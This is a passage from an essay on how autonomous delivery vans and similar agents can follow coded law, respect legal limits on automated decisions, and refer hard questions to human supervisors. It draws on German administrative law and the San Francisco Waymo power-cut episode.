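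In practice, the regress would often end after one round, because a ruling about something like a bank holiday is hard to misread. A ruling that "reasonably necessary" depends on the size of the load would be much harder to code, and the first attempt might well return to court. The public body responsible for the code therefore needs a deadline for each correction and a way for the winning party to check it. Without a deadline, a known error can persist, as it did with Australia's benefit cancellations.

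The coder also has to know which cases the ruling applies to. A parking adjudicator's decision settles only one ticket, but adjudicators must follow a High Court judgment in later appeals. A court normally declares what the order has always meant, so the van could lawfully have stopped in May. If the ruling had been stricter than the code, the van's earlier stops would have been unlawful even though it had followed official instructions.

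AULA would handle this by recording, for each act, the date on which the provision applied to it and the version in force when the agent checked. It would also track the status of court decisions and treat a higher court's overruling of a decision like an amendment to a statute. An auditor could then distinguish a van that ignored the code from one that followed code a court later rejected.

### Legal limits on automated decisions

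Some legislatures have restricted what machines may decide. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue an official decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. An authority has discretion when it may choose what to do once the legal conditions are met, and a margin of judgment when courts accept its own assessment of whether a condition is met, for example in grading an exam.

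The section restricts authorities rather than vehicles. A German authority could issue the van's permit automatically if the law provided for automation and entitled every qualifying applicant to a permit. It could not automate the decision on whether the piano movers deserve an extra hour.

Under the statutory wording, reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, a program could not exercise discretion even if it always chose as the best official would, because the wording contains no test of accuracy. The section does not exclude vague terms such as "prevailing public interest", which are hard for a program to apply but which courts can review in full. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, note that some scholars would exclude these terms too, but that the section's legislative history does not support them. The limit thus depends more on who has the authority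 to decide than on how well a program can decide, although legislators may also have wanted to confine automation to cases that computers could manage easily.

It is not always clear whether a decision involves discretion. If the circumstances leave an official only one lawful choice, German lawyers treat the discretion as reduced to zero, and a machine may be allowed to make the decision. Internal guidelines that commit an authority to using its discretion in a set way are a borderline case. If the parking manager adopted a guideline that every piano gets an hour, it would be debatable whether any discretion remained.

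Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer found only a few practical examples of fully automated decisions under these rules: broadcasting-fee notices and vehicle registration. Some scholars put traffic lights in the same legal category, which would mean drivers have been obeying automated official decisions for decades. A decision that breaches section 35a is usually unlawful but not void, and the breach may have no consequence. But if the program decided a matter that required discretion, the decision is also substantively flawed and may be void.

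Other legislatures set different limits on automated decisions. Bavaria's digital act of 2022 does not exclude discretionary decisions from automation, but it requires regular checks of the algorithms and gives people access to non-digital advice and hearings. Austrian law currently requires a human to approve official decisions, though a draft described by the Austrian Parliament would introduce fully automated ones. These differences suggest that legislatures can grant machines the authority to decide, within constitutional limits.

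The rules on automated decisions can still apply when a person signs the decision. An employee who approves whatever the software recommends adds little authority to it. Banks use credit scores from the German company Schufa when deciding on loans. The European Court of Justice held that such a score is itself an automated decision, which EU law prohibits in principle, if it largely determines the bank's refusal.

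### How to refer a question to a person

German tax law lists three situations in which an official takes over an automated assessment. The tax office's risk-management system may flag an anomaly, a random check may select the return, or the taxpayer may use a special section of the form to ask for a person. The taxpayer's request is useful because the program cannot flag a problem that its designers did not foresee. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority must also consider relevant facts that a party supplies and the automated process would miss.

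The van could use similar triggers. Its software would refer a question when two rules conflict, when a necessary fact is missing or when the code marks a term as needing judgment. The operator would add random checks and a telephone number on the side of the van for people it obstructs. AULA puts the mechanism that triggers referrals outside the agent, so the agent cannot suppress them. A model that learns from earlier answers may make the agent more cautious, but it cannot permit an act that the clauses forbid.

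What the agent does while it waits also has legal and practical consequences. Doing nothing is safe for the ticket-buying agent but not always for a vehicle. Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that autonomous cars generally stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, stopped Waymo cars blocked traffic. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, three or more of these cars got in the way of emergency crews. They held up one ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters who were responding to two fires. An operator therefore has to decide, for each kind of place, whether a waiting vehicle should pull over, drive round the block or do something else.

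The person who answers needs both the knowledge and the authority that the question requires. A remote worker can report whether a school bus has its signals on, although one of Waymo's workers got this wrong. Only the parking manager, however, can grant extra time. Germany's law on autonomous driving gives part of this job to a "technical supervisor". According to the consultancy Rödl & Partner, the planned law let the supervisor approve or specify a manoeuvre or deactivate the vehicle, while the vehicle did all the planning and steering. Under a Bundestag committee text, the supervisor assesses an alternative manoeuvre before releasing the vehicle to perform it. This division of labour is sensible because judging one proposed manoeuvre is quicker than steering a van by video.

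Once a person has answered a question, the operator should try to avoid asking it again. Under AULA, software could detect that a responsible person always approves a certain kind of act and propose a new clause for that person to approve once. The reviewer should also record which facts mattered, where the answer applies and when to reconsider it, so that a hurried answer about one street doesn't become a rule for every street in the country.

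### An ambulance at the loading bay

Suppose the van is parked in the loading bay with a valid permit while the courier is inside a shop, and an ambulance crew needs the space to reach someone who has collapsed. The permit allows the van to stay but does not require it to, so if there is a lawful space nearby, the van can warn the courier, close its doors and move without waiting for anyone's approval.

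Suppose instead that the only free space is in a bus lane closed to vans until ten. A human driver would probably check for buses and pull into it. The van's planner has removed the lane from its options, so the van needs help, and the referral might run as follows:

1. The van detects the ambulance, or a paramedic calls the number on its side. It finds that no lawful move is available.
2. While it waits, it raises its tail lift, closes its doors and checks that nobody is in the way. It can do all of this before anyone decides about the bus lane.
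3. It sends the supervisor a specific proposal: move 15 metres into the bus lane, which is clear, and leave when the ambulance does.
4. The supervisor checks the camera images and approves or rejects the move. If no answer arrives within ten seconds, the van follows an instruction that the operator approved beforehand for this situation.

The instruction in the last step cannot simply be "stay where you are", because the patient might die if the van does not move. The operator could reasonably decide in advance that the van should enter an empty bus lane at walking pace but never mount a pavement without human approval. Ten seconds is an example, and the operator would have to set the limit from tests.

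The supervisor can let the van move but has no power to suspend the bus-lane order. If a camera issues a ticket, the council can cancel it, or an adjudicator can decide whether the emergency excused the breach. A police officer at the scene could give the van a legally binding direction, if the van could understand it. Germany's state governments raised this point in 2021 when they asked for police signs and directions to be added to the technical requirements for autonomous vehicles (Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021).

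After the incident, the operator might add a rule for the whole fleet. In the notation used earlier for the loading bay:

```
b1:  before_ten                                     ⇒O   ¬enter_bus_lane
b2:  ambulance_needs_space, no_lawful_space, clear  ⇒P   enter_bus_lane
     b2 > b1
```

For now, b2 is company policy, and an adjudicator may reject it. The operator should therefore label it as policy and ask the council for an exemption. If the council amends its order to exempt vehicles making way for an ambulance, b2 becomes a coded version of the law, even though its code stays the same. An auditor could not later tell whether b2 was policy or law at the time of the incident unless the operator had recorded who approved it, in what capacity and when.

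### Whether constant referral defeats autonomy

A van that keeps requesting permission is hardly autonomous, and its operator may save little by removing the driver. The San Francisco power cut partly supports this objection. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but occasionally request confirmation from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the power cut, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some delayed answers added to the congestion.

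A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen even when referrals are rare. Suppose 1,000 vans each make 40 stops a day and refer 1% of them. At two minutes per question, the 400 referrals take about 13 hours of staff time, which two people can manage in a ten-hour day. But if a power cut makes 300 vans ask at once, an operator that planned for the average day and has only those two people will need five hours to reach the last van.

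Hiring more people to answer vehicles' questions helps only up to a point. Grouping the questions is a better solution because many of them are the same. One person could then tell all 300 vans how to treat a dark traffic signal in the time it takes to tell one. Grouping also helps when vehicles block each other. Stanford CIS observed this with some robotaxis and noted that remote assistance may struggle to resolve it if each vehicle is treated as independent. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo has since started a fleet-wide update that gives its cars more context about regional power outages.

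Blycha and colleagues reply that a person can exercise judgment in advance. Someone who sets the prices at which a computer may buy and sell shares is responsible for the trades, even without approving each one. Similarly, a parking manager who publishes the conditions for longer stays has decided thousands of cases before any van arrives. This works for cases that people can foresee, which probably include most of those at a loading bay.

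It is harder to stop tired reviewers from approving the remaining requests by reflex. AULA would respond to a surge in referrals by narrowing what the agent may do or by requiring a second approver. That is a reasonable precaution for unusual payments, but in a power cut a second approver would double the work and lengthen the queue. The right response therefore depends on whether delay is safe. Blycha and colleagues accept that their design cannot make a reviewer think carefully.

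Referral also fails when a car loses its connection. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. More staff or better grouping would not have helped a car that had lost its connection. Such a car needs an instruction it can follow alone, like the van's fallback for the ambulance.

Koopman called the San Francisco episode an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software was at fault. Missy Cummings, who studies autonomous systems at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode showed the need to regulate remote assistance. A regulator could require each operator to show how many requests it can answer at once, how long the slowest answer takes and what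 its vehicles do when no answer comes. If the vans on one street keep sending urgent requests that nobody can answer in time, the operator can send a human driver there until the council clarifies its rules.
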